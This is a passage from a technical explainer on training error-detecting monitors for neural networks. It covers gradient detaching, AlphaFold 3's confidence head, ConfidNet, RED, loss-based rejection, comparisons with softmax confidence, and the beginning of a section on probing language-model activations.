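Adding the two losses is safe because the detach keeps the monitor's gradient from reaching $\theta$. Without the detach, the monitor's loss could change $\theta$ even if the two networks had separate optimizers. PyTorch adds each new gradient to any gradient already stored for the same weight until the code clears it, so the monitor's gradient would remain in the stored gradient for $\theta$, and the base model's optimizer could apply it at its next step.

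### Frozen weights still pass gradients on

Freezing a layer stops its weights from changing, but it doesn't stop gradients from passing through the layer to trainable weights before it. Suppose a trainable adapter computes $k = \alpha x$ and a frozen layer then computes $h = Ak$. The gradient on the adapter's weight is

$$\frac{\partial L_M}{\partial \alpha} = \frac{\partial L_M}{\partial h}\cdot A\cdot x.$$

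The frozen weight $A$ still multiplies the gradient that flows back to the adapter, so if $A = 3$, that gradient is three times as large. Freezing $A$ only means that the optimizer doesn't use $\partial L_M/\partial A$ to update $A$.

In PyTorch, the result of an operation requires a gradient if any of its inputs does. In a fully frozen base model, neither the weights nor the input image requires one, so backpropagation ends at the monitor. If developers put a trainable adapter in an early layer, as Obeso and colleagues did for their stronger monitor, the gradient of the monitor's loss reaches the adapter through all the frozen layers in between.

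In *ZeroMAG*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) relied on gradients passing through frozen weights. To extend frozen networks for brain-wave recordings to other signals, such as eye movements, they trained a system to generate the weights of a suitable adapter. They first trained a decoder that turns a compact code into adapter weights, and froze it. They then trained the earlier part of the system, which produces the code, using losses that included how the generated adapter affected the predictions. The gradients of those losses reached this earlier part through the frozen decoder. A stop-gradient at the decoder's output would have blocked them.

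### AlphaFold 3's confidence head

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) introduced AlphaFold 3, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and the molecules bound to them. A large network called the trunk computes activations for every pair of building blocks. A diffusion module uses these activations to turn random atom positions into a structure by removing noise in many steps. A small network called the confidence head takes the trunk's activations and the predicted structure as input and estimates how far the prediction is from the true structure.

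AlphaFold 2 produced a complete structure at every training step, so its confidence measure could be trained directly on the error of that structure. AlphaFold 3's diffusion module is trained on only one noise-removal step at a time, so there is no finished structure whose error can be measured. Abramson and colleagues therefore added a "mini-rollout", a quick run of the whole generation process with larger steps than usual. They compared the resulting structure with the true one and trained the confidence head on the differences.

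The targets are graded rather than right or wrong. One of them, pLDDT, measures how accurately the model predicts the surroundings of a single atom. *the illustrated alphafold*, a guide to the model, explains that the training code compares the atom's distances to nearby atoms in the predicted and true structures. The code calculates the fraction of differences below each of four thresholds (4, 2, 1 and 0.5 ångströms), averages the four fractions and assigns the result to one of 50 bins. The head learns to predict the bin. Other targets measure errors in the relative positions of two building blocks.

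The article's diagram of the training set-up marks the stopped gradient with a stop sign. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2025), who reproduced the model in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, write that AlphaFold 3's training procedure trains the confidence head alongside the rest of the model but cuts all gradients from the confidence task to the rest. Likewise, according to *the illustrated alphafold*, the total loss contains a confidence term, but that term's gradients update only the confidence heads.

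The target needs detaching too, since the error depends on atom positions that the base model generated. The code of OpenFold3, a reimplementation by the AlQuraishi Laboratory (2026), runs the rollout with gradient recording off, so neither the predicted positions nor any error computed from them carries a gradient. This corresponds to detaching $t$ in the example above.

Even with its gradient blocked, the confidence head helps choose which structure a user sees, though it doesn't alter the structures themselves. AlphaFold 3 normally generates 25 candidates, five from each of five random starting points, and returns the one with the best confidence-based ranking. For antibodies bound to their targets, Abramson and colleagues found that the top-ranked structure kept improving with up to 1,000 starting points.

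*AlphaInterp* suggests that AlphaFold 3's trunk holds information about its own errors even though the gradient from the confidence loss is blocked. The study used ridge regression, a simple linear method, to predict the model's overall confidence score from the trunk's pair activations. The share of variance explained rose from 0.34 at an early point in the computation to 0.86 at the end. Since the confidence loss never trained the trunk, training on structures must have put that information there. But the regression predicted the confidence head's score, not the actual error, and some agreement is expected because the head takes those same final activations as input.

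Wohlwend and colleagues trained Boltz-1 in two stages, partly so that they could experiment on each component separately. Its confidence model is much larger than AlphaFold 3's, with all the components of the trunk, including a stack of 48 layers, where AlphaFold 3's has four main layers. It starts from a copy of the trained trunk's weights, much as ConfidNet starts from a duplicated encoder. They report no direct comparison at full size, so it's unclear how much better the larger confidence model is. Boltz-1's successor, *Boltz-2*, adds a component that predicts how strongly a molecule binds. This component was trained last, with its gradients detached from the trunk.

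### Yoo and Kweon's loss prediction

Yoo and Kweon (2019), in *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, stopped the monitor's gradient only partway through training. Active learning reduces the amount of labelling needed: a model picks the unlabelled examples it would learn most from, people label them, and training continues on the larger set. Yoo and Kweon wanted to pick the examples with the highest loss. Because the loss can't be computed without a label, they trained a small "loss prediction module" to estimate it.

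For CIFAR-10 the base model was an 18-layer image classifier, and the module read activations from four places in it. It condensed each set into 128 numbers, joined them and computed a single predicted loss. The classifier and the module trained together on

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_M,$$

with $\lambda = 1$. Each round of training lasted 200 epochs (passes through the labelled images), and after epoch 120 the module's gradient no longer reached the classifier. In a second task, locating people's joints in photographs, the cut came after 75 of 125 epochs. For a third, drawing boxes around objects, the paper mentions no cut.

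In the first two tasks, the monitor's loss changed the base model's weights for 60% of the training. Stopping the gradient afterward can't undo this, because the last 80 epochs start from those weights. The design also uses the monitor's scores to select new training data, which the independence constraint rules out. Both choices fit Yoo and Kweon's goal, which was to improve the base model rather than preserve it.

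*Stream-based Active Learning by Exploiting Temporal Properties in Perception* (2023) compared cutting the monitor's gradient partway with never cutting it, and found mostly small differences in how much labelling the method saved. The paper doesn't explain why it cuts the gradient at that point.

Yoo and Kweon first tried to train the module on the squared difference between predicted and actual loss, and it performed poorly. The actual losses shrink as the classifier improves, so the module spent its effort on following their overall size instead of learning which images were harder. They switched to comparing images in pairs. For images $i$ and $j$ with actual losses $l_i$ and $l_j$ and predictions $\hat{l}_i$ and $\hat{l}_j$, the module's loss is

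$$L_M = \max\bigl(0,\; -s\,(\hat{l}_i - \hat{l}_j) + \xi\bigr),$$

where $s$ is $+1$ if $l_i > l_j$ and $-1$ otherwise, and the margin $\xi$ is 1. Suppose the actual losses are 2.3 and 0.1 and the predictions are 0.5 and 0.2. The order is right but the gap is only 0.3, so the penalty is 0.7. If the actual losses later fall to 0.5 and 0.02, the penalty stays the same, whereas a squared-error target would require the predictions to shrink too. The actual losses determine only the sign $s$, so this target passes no gradient to the classifier even if the code forgets to detach it.

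By the last round, the module put 91% of pairs of CIFAR-10 test images in the right order, compared with about 75% for the joints and 70% for the boxes. The classifier reached 91.0% accuracy when it learned from images chosen by the module and 87.6% when it learned from randomly chosen images. Choosing images by entropy, which measures how spread out the classifier's own probabilities are and needs no training, gave only slightly lower accuracy than the module, at 90.6%.

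### Following a moving base model

The shrinking loss is one of several things that change while a monitor trains alongside a base model. Detaching $h$ stops the monitor's gradient from reaching the base model, but the monitor must still adapt to every change in the base model.

The worked example shows this after a single step. With both $h$ and the target detached, $w$ rises from 1 to 1.02. If $u$ and $v$ stay at 2, the monitor's prediction rises from 2 to 2.04 because $h$ is larger, while the actual squared error falls from 1 to 0.92. The monitor's overestimate therefore grows from 1 to 1.12, even though its weights have not changed. Its own training step would lower $u$ by 0.01, which offsets only about a tenth of the growth in the overestimate.

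In a larger network the error labels also change. The base model may misclassify an image in the tenth epoch but classify it correctly in the hundredth, so the monitor has to unlearn the old label. The error rate falls as well, and a monitor that lags behind will raise too many alarms. The second-order network of Cleeremans and colleagues had to adjust to such a fall.

Different kinds of error can become less common at different points in training. AlphaFold 3 reached 97% of its best accuracy on structure within single chains in the first 20,000 training steps, but needed 60,000 to reach that level on contacts between proteins. Between those points, a growing share of the errors were in the contacts, so the confidence head had to learn from a changing mix of errors.

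Training the monitor to rank pairs of examples means it doesn't have to track the overall size of the loss, but it must still adapt to changes in the activations and in which examples are hard. Lowering the learning rate late in training should help, because the base model then changes less between monitor updates. The most direct remedy is to freeze the base model at the end and continue training only the monitor. OpenFold3 has a setting that trains only the confidence part by turning off gradients in the trunk.

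### What a correct detach leaves open

A stop-gradient blocks one route from the monitor to the base model. Several others don't involve the monitor's gradient reaching $\theta$ at all.

Batch normalization, a common type of layer, rescales activations using their mean and variance over the current batch of examples. It also keeps running averages of both, which the finished model uses instead. In training mode, these averages update whenever data pass through the layer, even with gradient recording off. Suppose the stored mean of an activation is 0, its mean on the monitor's data is 5, and each batch moves the stored mean a tenth of the way toward 5. After 20 batches, the stored mean is about 4.4, which probably changes the base model's answers even though its trained weights are the same. Putting the base model in evaluation mode keeps the stored averages fixed.

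Dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, also depends on the mode. If developers leave it on while collecting data for the monitor, the stored weights don't change, but the activations and error labels come from a noisier network than the one in use. The monitor may then learn to predict errors that the finished model doesn't make.

When both networks are learning, the monitor can also subtly affect the base model through a shared random-number generator. In OpenFold3, the confidence rollout and the training of the diffusion module draw from the same generator, so removing the rollout would change some of the later random choices in the base model's training unless the code resets the generator. The base model's weights would then be different, though not pushed in any particular direction.

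Gradient clipping can slow the base model's training if it treats the base model and the monitor as one network. Developers often limit the combined length of all gradients in a step, and scale every gradient down when that length exceeds the limit. In the worked example with both detaches in place, the gradients are −2 for $w$, −1 for $v$ and +1 for the monitor's weight $u$. With a limit of 1, the gradient on $w$ becomes −0.89 if only the base model is clipped and −0.82 if the monitor is included. If the monitor's gradient were 10, the gradient on $w$ would shrink to −0.20. Clipping the two networks separately keeps the monitor's gradient from affecting the base model's.

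Weight decay pulls weights slightly towards zero at each step. If the base model is finished but its weights are still on the optimizer's list with gradients of zero, they keep shrinking. Yoo and Kweon's CIFAR-10 experiment starts with a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005. At those values, 10,000 steps of plain gradient descent would reduce such a weight to about 61% of its original size. PyTorch skips weights that have no gradient at all, so whether the weights shrink can depend on how the code clears old gradients.

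Even with a stop-gradient, developers can let the monitor influence the base model. They usually save several versions, or checkpoints, during training and keep the best. Choosing the one with the highest monitor AUROC risks the problem that Jaeger and colleagues warned of, a worse base model whose errors are easier to detect. Abramson and colleagues selected their checkpoint by a weighted average of metrics, mainly the accuracy of the predicted structures. This satisfies the independence constraint as long as the average excludes the confidence head's own performance. The monitor also influences the base model if developers use its score as a reward in reinforcement learning.

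Most of these leaks are easy to test for. After backpropagating the monitor's loss alone, developers can check that no weight in $\theta$ has received a gradient. For a frozen model, they can compare the complete saved file, including the running averages, and the model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs before and after training the monitor. For a model that is still learning, they can train it for a few hundred steps with the monitor and again without it, from the same random seed, and compare the weights. Some GPU calculations vary slightly from run to run, so they should first check how much two runs without the monitor differ.

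## What the monitor is trained to predict, and on which data

Developers must choose what number the monitor should predict for each training input and which inputs to train it on. The obvious target is a label for whether the base model made an error. But a good base model makes few errors, especially on its own training data, so the monitor may have very few to learn from. Researchers have proposed other targets to get more information from each example.

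### Possible targets

The table shows four answers from a classifier with ten classes. Here $p_{\hat y}$ is the probability of the class it chose, and $p_y$ is the probability it gave to the true class.

| Answer | $p_{\hat y}$ | $p_y$ | Error label $e$ | Loss $-\ln p_y$ | Ratio $p_y/p_{\hat y}$ | Residual $(1-e)-p_{\hat y}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, confident | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | +0.01 |
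| Right, hesitant | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.80 | 1 | +0.55 |
| Wrong, close | 0.48 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.94 | −0.48 |
| Wrong, confident | 0.99 | 0.001 | 1 | 6.9 | 0.001 | −0.99 |

The error label marks only whether the base model's answer is right, so it doesn't distinguish true positives from true negatives, or false positives from false negatives. If the base model misclassifies 10 of 1,000 training images, the other 990 all get the same label, and the monitor has only 10 examples from which to learn what an error looks like.

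The true class probability $p_y$ separates hesitant answers from confident ones, so the monitor can learn from every image. For right answers, however, $p_y$ equals the maximum class probability, which the base model already provides. The monitor therefore learns to reproduce that maximum from the 990 right answers, and learns where to depart from it only from the 10 errors. This is still a better start than learning a ranking from the 10 errors alone.

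The loss contains the same information as $p_y$ on a different scale. If a monitor trained with squared error mistakes the confident wrong answer for the confident right one, its squared error is about 48 on the loss scale but less than 1 on the probability scale. A few confident errors can therefore dominate the training of a monitor that predicts the loss. The developers may want this, unless those images are mislabeled.

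A monitor trained to predict the residual learns only a correction to the softmax score. If it learns nothing, it predicts zero everywhere and leaves the softmax ranking unchanged.

More data changes the comparison. A monitor that minimizes squared error ends up predicting the average target over all the inputs it cannot tell apart. Suppose these inputs share the same softmax probabilities $p_k$, and let $q_k$ be the fraction of them whose true class is $k$. If the target is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the average is $q_{\hat y}$, the actual chance that the answer is right, and no other score the monitor could compute would rank errors better. With the true class probability as the target, the average is

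$$\sum_k q_k\,p_k,$$

which can give a worse ranking. Imagine a perfectly calibrated base model, so that $q_k = p_k$. It splits one input evenly between two classes, and gives another input 0.55 for one class and 0.05 for each of the other nine. The first answer is wrong 50% of the time and the second 45%. But the averages are 0.5 and 0.325, so the monitor would raise an alarm on the second input first. With enough errors to learn from, right/wrong labels are therefore at least as good, and the true class probability can only have an advantage when errors are scarce.

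### ConfidNet

*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) proposed the true class probability as a target and introduced a monitor, ConfidNet, to learn it. The paper gave two guarantees for a classifier with $K$ classes.

If $p_y > 1/2$, the answer is right. The other classes share less than 1/2 between them, so none can have a higher probability than the true class.

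If $p_y < 1/K$, the answer is wrong. If it were right, the true class would have the highest probability, so all $K$ probabilities would be below $1/K$ and would add up to less than 1.

When $p_y$ is between $1/K$ and $1/2$, the answer can be right or wrong, as with the two answers in the table that have a $p_y$ of 0.45. Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap between right and wrong answers in practice, possibly because modern networks are so overconfident that few of their probabilities fall in the middle. The ratio $p_y/p_{\hat y}$ removes the overlap, since it is 1 for every right answer and below 1 for every wrong one, but it also gives all right answers the same target again.

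The guarantees apply to the actual $p_y$, which nobody knows while the system is in use. They need not hold for the monitor's estimate, as a NeurIPS reviewer of *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019) pointed out. An output of 0.6 from ConfidNet therefore doesn't prove that the answer is right.

Training has two stages, both after the classifier is finished. In the first stage the whole classifier is frozen. ConfidNet consists of five fully connected layers that read the classifier's next-to-last layer and output a number $\hat c(x)$ between 0 and 1. Its loss is the mean squared error

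$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(\hat c(x_i) - p_{y_i}\bigr)^2.$$

In the second stage, Corbière and colleagues train a copy of the classifier's encoder together with ConfidNet. They turn dropout off and lower the learning rate so the copy stays close to the original. When they left dropout on, this stage brought no improvement.

The results below compare ConfidNet with the maximum class probability. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CamVid contains road scenes in which the network classifies every pixel.

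| Data and base model | AUPR-Error, softmax | AUPR-Error, ConfidNet | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 0.377 | 0.574 | 0.971 | 0.978 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 0.351 | 0.459 | 0.986 | 0.988 |
| SVHN, small convolutional network | 0.482 | 0.507 | 0.932 | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.454 | 0.499 | 0.915 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 0.720 | 0.737 | 0.857 | 0.863 |
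| CamVid, SegNet | 0.485 | 0.505 | 0.844 | 0.850 |

ConfidNet is ahead everywhere, but only the MNIST networks show a large gain in AUPR-Error, and no AUROC rises by more than 0.007.

Only part of this gain comes from the new target. On CIFAR-10, the same monitor trained on right/wrong labels reached 0.480, which is more than half of the gain from 0.454 to 0.499. Training it to predict the ratio gave 0.488 on CIFAR-10, but on CamVid the ratio did slightly better than the true class probability (0.514 against 0.505). One NeurIPS reviewer considered the advantage over right/wrong labels too small to be statistically significant.

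The duplicated encoder raised AUPR-Error from 0.439 to 0.459 on MNIST with the convolutional network, and from 0.727 to 0.737 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 increase is more than half of the total gain over softmax, so a monitor limited to the frozen features would have gained only 0.007.

*Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the work, reports averages over five runs. On CIFAR-10, AUPR-Error was 0.484 for softmax and 0.537 for ConfidNet, with standard deviations below 0.01, so ConfidNet's advantage there is unlikely to be luck. The MNIST results are less stable. The softmax score for the network with one hidden layer rose from 0.377 in 2019 to 0.473 in 2020, a change about half the size of ConfidNet's original gain. The network makes so few errors on the test set that a handful of them can change the result.

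The 2020 paper also explains that a graded target might help when few errors are available, because the true class probability conveys more about each answer than a right/wrong label. This agrees with the calculation above, where right/wrong labels do better only when there are many errors.

### Few errors remain in the training set

All three NeurIPS reviewers asked why Corbière and colleagues had trained ConfidNet on the same images as the classifier. Developers often train a network until it classifies every training image correctly. The true class probability then equals the maximum class probability on all of those images, so a monitor that learns to predict the true class probability perfectly only reproduces the maximum softmax probability. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) also warns that ConfidNet and similar monitors may fail when training accuracy is high.

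The monitor's inputs also differ between training images and new ones, because the base model has adjusted its weights to fit the training images and tends to be more confident on them. A monitor trained on these images may rank the base model's answers on new images well but score them too high.

The reviewers suggested training the monitor on held-out data, meaning labelled images that the base model has not trained on. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* reports how results changed when 10% of the images were held out for the monitor. On MNIST with one hidden layer, AUPR-Error fell from 0.573 to 0.334, below the softmax baseline of 0.377. Results for the other MNIST network and for SVHN were also slightly below softmax. AUPR-Error fell by 0.010 on CIFAR-10 and by almost nothing on CamVid, and it rose from 0.737 to 0.739 on CIFAR-100.

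The number of errors explains much of this. On MNIST, the classifier was more than 97% accurate on both sets. At 98% accuracy, it would make about 120 errors on the 6,000 held-out images and about 1,080 on the 54,000 training images. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 95.6% on the 45,000 training images and 66.0% on the 5,000 held-out ones, which gives about 2,000 and 1,700 errors. Using held-out data therefore gave the monitor nearly 90% fewer errors to learn from on MNIST, but only slightly fewer on CIFAR-100, where the held-out errors were also of the kind the base model makes in use.

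A larger held-out set would contain more errors but leave fewer images for training the base model. If the base model is already trained, its developers can collect and label new images instead. At an error rate of 1%, they would need about 100,000 labelled images to find 1,000 errors.

### Cross-fitted predictions

Cross-fitting provides out-of-sample error labels for the whole training set. The developers divide the data into, say, five parts and train five temporary classifiers, each on four of the parts. Each classifier predicts the classes of the images in the remaining part, so every training image gets one prediction from a network that was not trained on it. On CIFAR-100, at 66% accuracy, the 50,000 training images would yield about 17,000 errors, ten times as many as a held-out set of 5,000.

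The base model can still train on all the data, but the error labels record the temporary classifiers' errors, not the base model's. These labels carry over to the base model if the errors come from the images, for instance because an animal is half hidden, but less so if they come from chance variation in training. The temporary classifiers trained on a fifth less data than the base model, so they probably make somewhat more errors.

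Activations cause a bigger difficulty. Two networks that start from different random weights can compute similar features in different places, so the 17th activation in one has no particular relation to the 17th in the other. A monitor trained on the activations of all five temporary classifiers would therefore probably not work on the base model. The monitor could instead take an input that has the same meaning in every network, such as the softmax probabilities or the image itself. Pairing the temporary classifiers' labels with the base model's own activations would cause another problem, because the base model has trained on those images and its activations on them would be unlike its activations on new images.

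Cross-fitting also requires five extra training runs, which is infeasible for a very large model. It takes much less compute when the classifier is a single layer on top of a frozen, pre-trained network, because only that layer has to be trained five times and all the copies use the same activations.

### RED

Qiu and Miikkulainen used the residual as a target in a method called RED, for residual-based error detection. For each training example they subtract the maximum class probability $\hat c_i$ from 1 if the answer is right and from 0 if it is wrong:

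$$r_i = (1-e_i) - \hat c_i.$$

A Gaussian process then learns to predict these residuals. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a value for a new input from the values of similar training inputs, and it also gives a variance that shows how uncertain the prediction is. A function called a kernel measures the similarity. RED's kernel adds up two parts, one for the raw inputs and one for the base model's softmax probabilities $\mathbf{p}$:

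$$k(i,j) = k_{\text{in}}(x_i,x_j) + k_{\text{out}}(\mathbf{p}_i,\mathbf{p}_j).$$

Let $K$ be the table of similarities between all pairs of training examples, $k_*$ the list of similarities between a new input and each training example, $k_{**}$ the new input's similarity to itself and $\sigma_n^2$ the amount of noise in the residuals. The predicted residual and its variance are

$$\bar r_* = k_*^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} r, \qquad v_* = k_{**} - k_*^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_*.$$

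RED's confidence score is $\hat c_* + \bar r_*$, so a low score triggers the alarm.

In a simple example, the only training data is a wrong answer with a probability of 0.9, so its residual is −0.9. Each input has a similarity of 1 to itself, and the noise is 0.1. If a new answer also has a probability of 0.9 and its similarity to the wrong answer is 0.8, the predicted residual is $0.8 \times (-0.9)/1.1 \approx -0.65$. This lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.25, with a variance of 0.42. If the similarity is only 0.01, the score is 0.89 and the variance is almost 1.

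RED therefore falls back on the softmax score when an input is unlike anything in the monitor's training data. Qiu and Miikkulainen see this as a reason that adding RED to a classifier carries almost no risk. But the softmax score is least reliable on unfamiliar inputs, so developers who use only RED's score can still get a confident mistake. They can use the score's high variance as a warning in such cases.

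Qiu and Miikkulainen tested RED on 125 small data sets, mostly tables of measurements, from a public collection at the University of California, Irvine. RED's AUPR-Error was significantly higher than that of the maximum class probability on 90 data sets, significantly lower on none, and not significantly different on 32. Its AUROC was significantly higher on 61, significantly lower on one, and not significantly different on 60. ConfidNet had a worse average rank than plain softmax.

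They also tested larger image classifiers, with these values of AUPR-Error:

| Score | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | CIFAR-10, wide residual network | CIFAR-100, VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RED | 0.498 | 0.525 | 0.734 |
| Trust Score | 0.487 | 0.511 | 0.726 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.478 | 0.481 | 0.729 |
| Maximum class probability | 0.470 | 0.487 | 0.718 |
| ConfidNet | 0.457 | 0.483 | 0.721 |
| Introspection-Net | 0.420 | 0.404 | 0.697 |

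Trust Score compares an input's distance to the class the base model chose with its distance to the nearest other class. Introspection-Net is an ordinary neural network that reads the logits and predicts whether the answer is right. RED also read the logits and learned from the same right/wrong labels, but it performed much better than Introspection-Net, probably partly because it starts from the softmax score. RED's Gaussian process also mattered, since replacing it with a Bayesian linear model made AUPR-Error significantly worse on 76 of the UCI data sets and better on none.

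ConfidNet performed poorly on CIFAR-10, which contradicts the results of Corbière and colleagues, but the comparison did not quite use ConfidNet's original setup. In the image tests, every method received the logits as input, which for CIFAR-10 are ten numbers per image. The original ConfidNet takes its input from the next-to-last layer, which carries much more information, and tunes its own encoder.

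The variance can separate unfamiliar inputs from ordinary errors. When Qiu and Miikkulainen mixed random-noise inputs into the UCI test sets, the variance detected them significantly better than the maximum class probability on 101 data sets and worse on 11. When they showed images of house numbers to a CIFAR-10 classifier, the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.86 for the variance and 0.83 for the maximum class probability.

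RED's advantage over softmax was largest when there were few errors to learn from or the base model was very accurate. RED still needs some errors, because if the base model gets every training and validation example right, every residual is positive and RED has no example of a confident wrong answer. Qiu and Miikkulainen suggest reserving some data that contain at least one error.

### Loss-based rejection

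In *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring*, Scholz, Hauer and colleagues wanted a monitor that catches confident errors in particular. A softmax threshold of 0.9 misses every wrong prediction that the network gives a probability above 0.9, and those are the errors a car or a medical device would act on.

This monitor is a second classifier that predicts from the image whether the base model's loss on it exceeds a threshold $t$. A wrong answer gives the true class a probability of at most 1/2, so its loss is at least $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.693$. A right answer has a loss of at most $\ln K$ for $K$ classes, or about 2.3 for ten classes. These two bounds are ConfidNet's guarantees on a logarithmic scale. With $t$ just under 0.693, the label "high loss" covers every error and relatively few right answers.

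The monitor did not learn this distinction well with $t = 0.6$, so Scholz and colleagues lowered the threshold until the high-loss class had enough examples. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, they used $t = 0.1$, which labels an image as high-loss when the base model gives the true class a probability below about 0.90. That labeled 3,153 of the 10,000 test images as high-loss, although the base model misclassified only 1,196. The lower threshold helps with the scarcity of errors by adding correct but less confident answers to the high-loss class, but it also makes the monitor reject many correct answers.

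The monitor was trained on data held back from the base model: 10,000 images for Fashion-MNIST and 7,840 for a 43-class set of German traffic signs. The results are percentages of all test inputs.

| Data and method | Rejected | Wrong and accepted | Right and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, no rejection | 0 | 12.0 | 88.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, monitor | 37.1 | 2.1 | 60.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, softmax below 0.9 | 29.0 | 1.9 | 69.0 |
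| Traffic signs, no rejection | 0 | 9.5 | 90.5 |
| Traffic signs, monitor | 44.7 | 2.1 | 53.2 |
| Traffic signs, softmax below 0.8 | 14.8 | 2.3 | 82.9 |

On both data sets, the softmax threshold misses about as many errors as the monitor but rejects far fewer correct answers than the monitor does. On the traffic signs, the monitor rejects three times as many inputs as the threshold does. But the monitor catches some errors at every level of confidence, as Scholz and colleagues intended, so it may be worth using in a system that already ignores low-confidence answers. It would then only have to check the confident ones.

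The base models in this test were weak. The traffic-sign network was 90.5% accurate, while others had achieved more than 99% with an improved version of the same architecture and better-prepared data. Scholz and colleagues acknowledge that the base model might have been more accurate if they had also trained it on the images they held back for the monitor.

### The softmax objection

If plain softmax does this well, a monitor may not be worth training. The strongest evidence for this view is the comparison by Jaeger and colleagues described earlier, in which softmax was the best method overall. They faulted the way researchers had tested new methods. Research on misclassified images, on unfamiliar inputs and on abstention used different measures and baselines, so methods closely related to ConfidNet had never been compared with it. Most tests of error detection also used images from the same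 source as the training data, whereas Jaeger and colleagues included blurred and noisy images, new subtypes of known classes and entirely new classes.

More recent tests of other scores gave similar results. In the classifier that *ShiftGuard* studied, the maximum class probability, the entropy and a combination of two signals all had an AUROC of about 0.923, and the combination's tiny advantage could have been due to chance. The distance between an image's features and those of known images reached only 0.822. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested a score based on whether the base model's answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. On 16 configurations of frozen image classifiers, this score was always worse than softmax confidence, by 0.057 in AUROC on average (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073).

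*K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax* (Cacioli, 2026) offers an explanation for one kind of confidence score. The base model is a predictive coding network, in which each layer also has weights that predict the activations of the layer below. The network's energy is the sum of the squared errors of these predictions, plus a cross-entropy term at the output. To compute the score, Cacioli sets the output to each of the $K$ classes in turn, lets the inner activations settle, and records the energy $E_k$. The score is the gap between the lowest and second-lowest energies.

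This score depends on every layer, so it would seem to contain more than the softmax probabilities. But Cacioli argues that

$$E_k(x) \approx -\log p_k(x) + R_k(x) + C(x).$$

$C$ is the same for every class, so it cancels in the gap. $R_k$ contains the prediction errors of the lower layers, and nothing in training makes it larger or smaller for right answers than for wrong ones. The gap is therefore the difference between two classes' log-probabilities plus near-noise, so the score should be no better than softmax and usually worse. The argument assumes that the inner activations hardly change while they settle, and Cacioli measured an average change of about 0.0001. It also assumes that the network predicts the layer below the output well only when the output is set to the true class.

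On CIFAR-10 after 25 epochs, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.766, compared with 0.871 for softmax. Its AUROC was lower than softmax's at all five checkpoints and in every variation of the training and settling procedure that Cacioli tried. These results come from one small network, one random seed and 1,280 test images, and Cacioli does not claim to have proved an upper limit. The lowest-energy class was also right less often than the softmax answer (69.9% against 78.2%), so the two AUROCs may be calculated on different sets of errors.

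The energy score, the consistency score and *ShiftGuard*'s distance are not trained on error labels. Their results suggest that reading more of the network is not enough to beat softmax, but they do not show whether a monitor trained on errors can. ConfidNet and RED both beat softmax in their developers' own tests, RED on many data sets, though by small margins on the larger image classifiers.

Softmax also detects errors poorly on some data. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) measured its AUROC on several variants of ImageNet. It was 0.85 on noisy images and 0.82 on drawings and other renditions, but only 0.55, close to chance, on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that its makers chose because a standard classifier got them wrong. Other scores computed from the logits did no better than 0.57 on that set. The logits may contain little information about such errors, in which case a monitor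 would have to find evidence of them elsewhere.

A trained monitor can improve on softmax only if some answers are wrong more often than others with the same softmax probability, and if the monitor's input helps distinguish them. *ShiftGuard*'s classifier recognized 97% of the automobiles but only 84% of the cats, and most of its errors confused one animal with another. An answer of "cat" at 0.98 may therefore be more likely to be wrong than "automobile" at 0.98, and a monitor could learn this from the predicted class alone. Developers can test whether a monitor detects such differences by grouping held-out answers with nearly equal softmax probabilities and measuring the monitor's AUROC within each group. If the AUROC is close to 0.5 in every group, the monitor has learned little beyond the softmax score.

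## Monitors that read a language model's internal states

An image classifier picks one answer from a fixed list, so labeling an error takes a single comparison with the correct answer. A language model writes its answer token by token, and a reply of a few hundred tokens can contain a correct result, an invented citation and a faulty reasoning step. Before training a monitor, developers must therefore choose which pieces of text to label as correct or wrong, how to obtain those labels, and where in the network the monitor reads the model's internal states.

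### Answers, claims and reasoning steps

If a question has a known solution, a program can extract the model's final answer and compare it with an answer key. This takes almost no effort, but it gives the whole text a single label. If the answer is wrong after fifty steps, the label doesn't show which step was wrong, and bad reasoning that reaches the right answer is labeled correct.

Developers can also label a single claim, such as a name or a citation. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, asked two small language models for the catalogue numbers of known software weaknesses and attack techniques. They labelled a response as an error if any of its numbers was not in the catalogue. This method does not catch a real number that belongs to a different weakness.

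Individual reasoning steps rarely have reference answers. Developers can ask a second language model to judge whether each step is valid, usually with the correct final answer in view. They can instead measure whether the base model can still reach the right answer after a step, by having it continue from there several times and counting how many continuations succeed.

A language model also produces many more lists of activations that a monitor could read. A model with 36 layers computes 18,000 of them while writing a 500-token reply. In most language models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole answer. Many monitors read only that token. Others average the activations over a stretch of text, as Li and colleagues did with the tokens of the catalogue numbers.

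### A linear probe on one layer

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) is an early source for this kind of monitor. According to Li and colleagues, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network that could tell true statements from false ones using a language model's intermediate activations. Labeling statements as true or false identifies the base model's errors only if the model gave those statements as its own answers.

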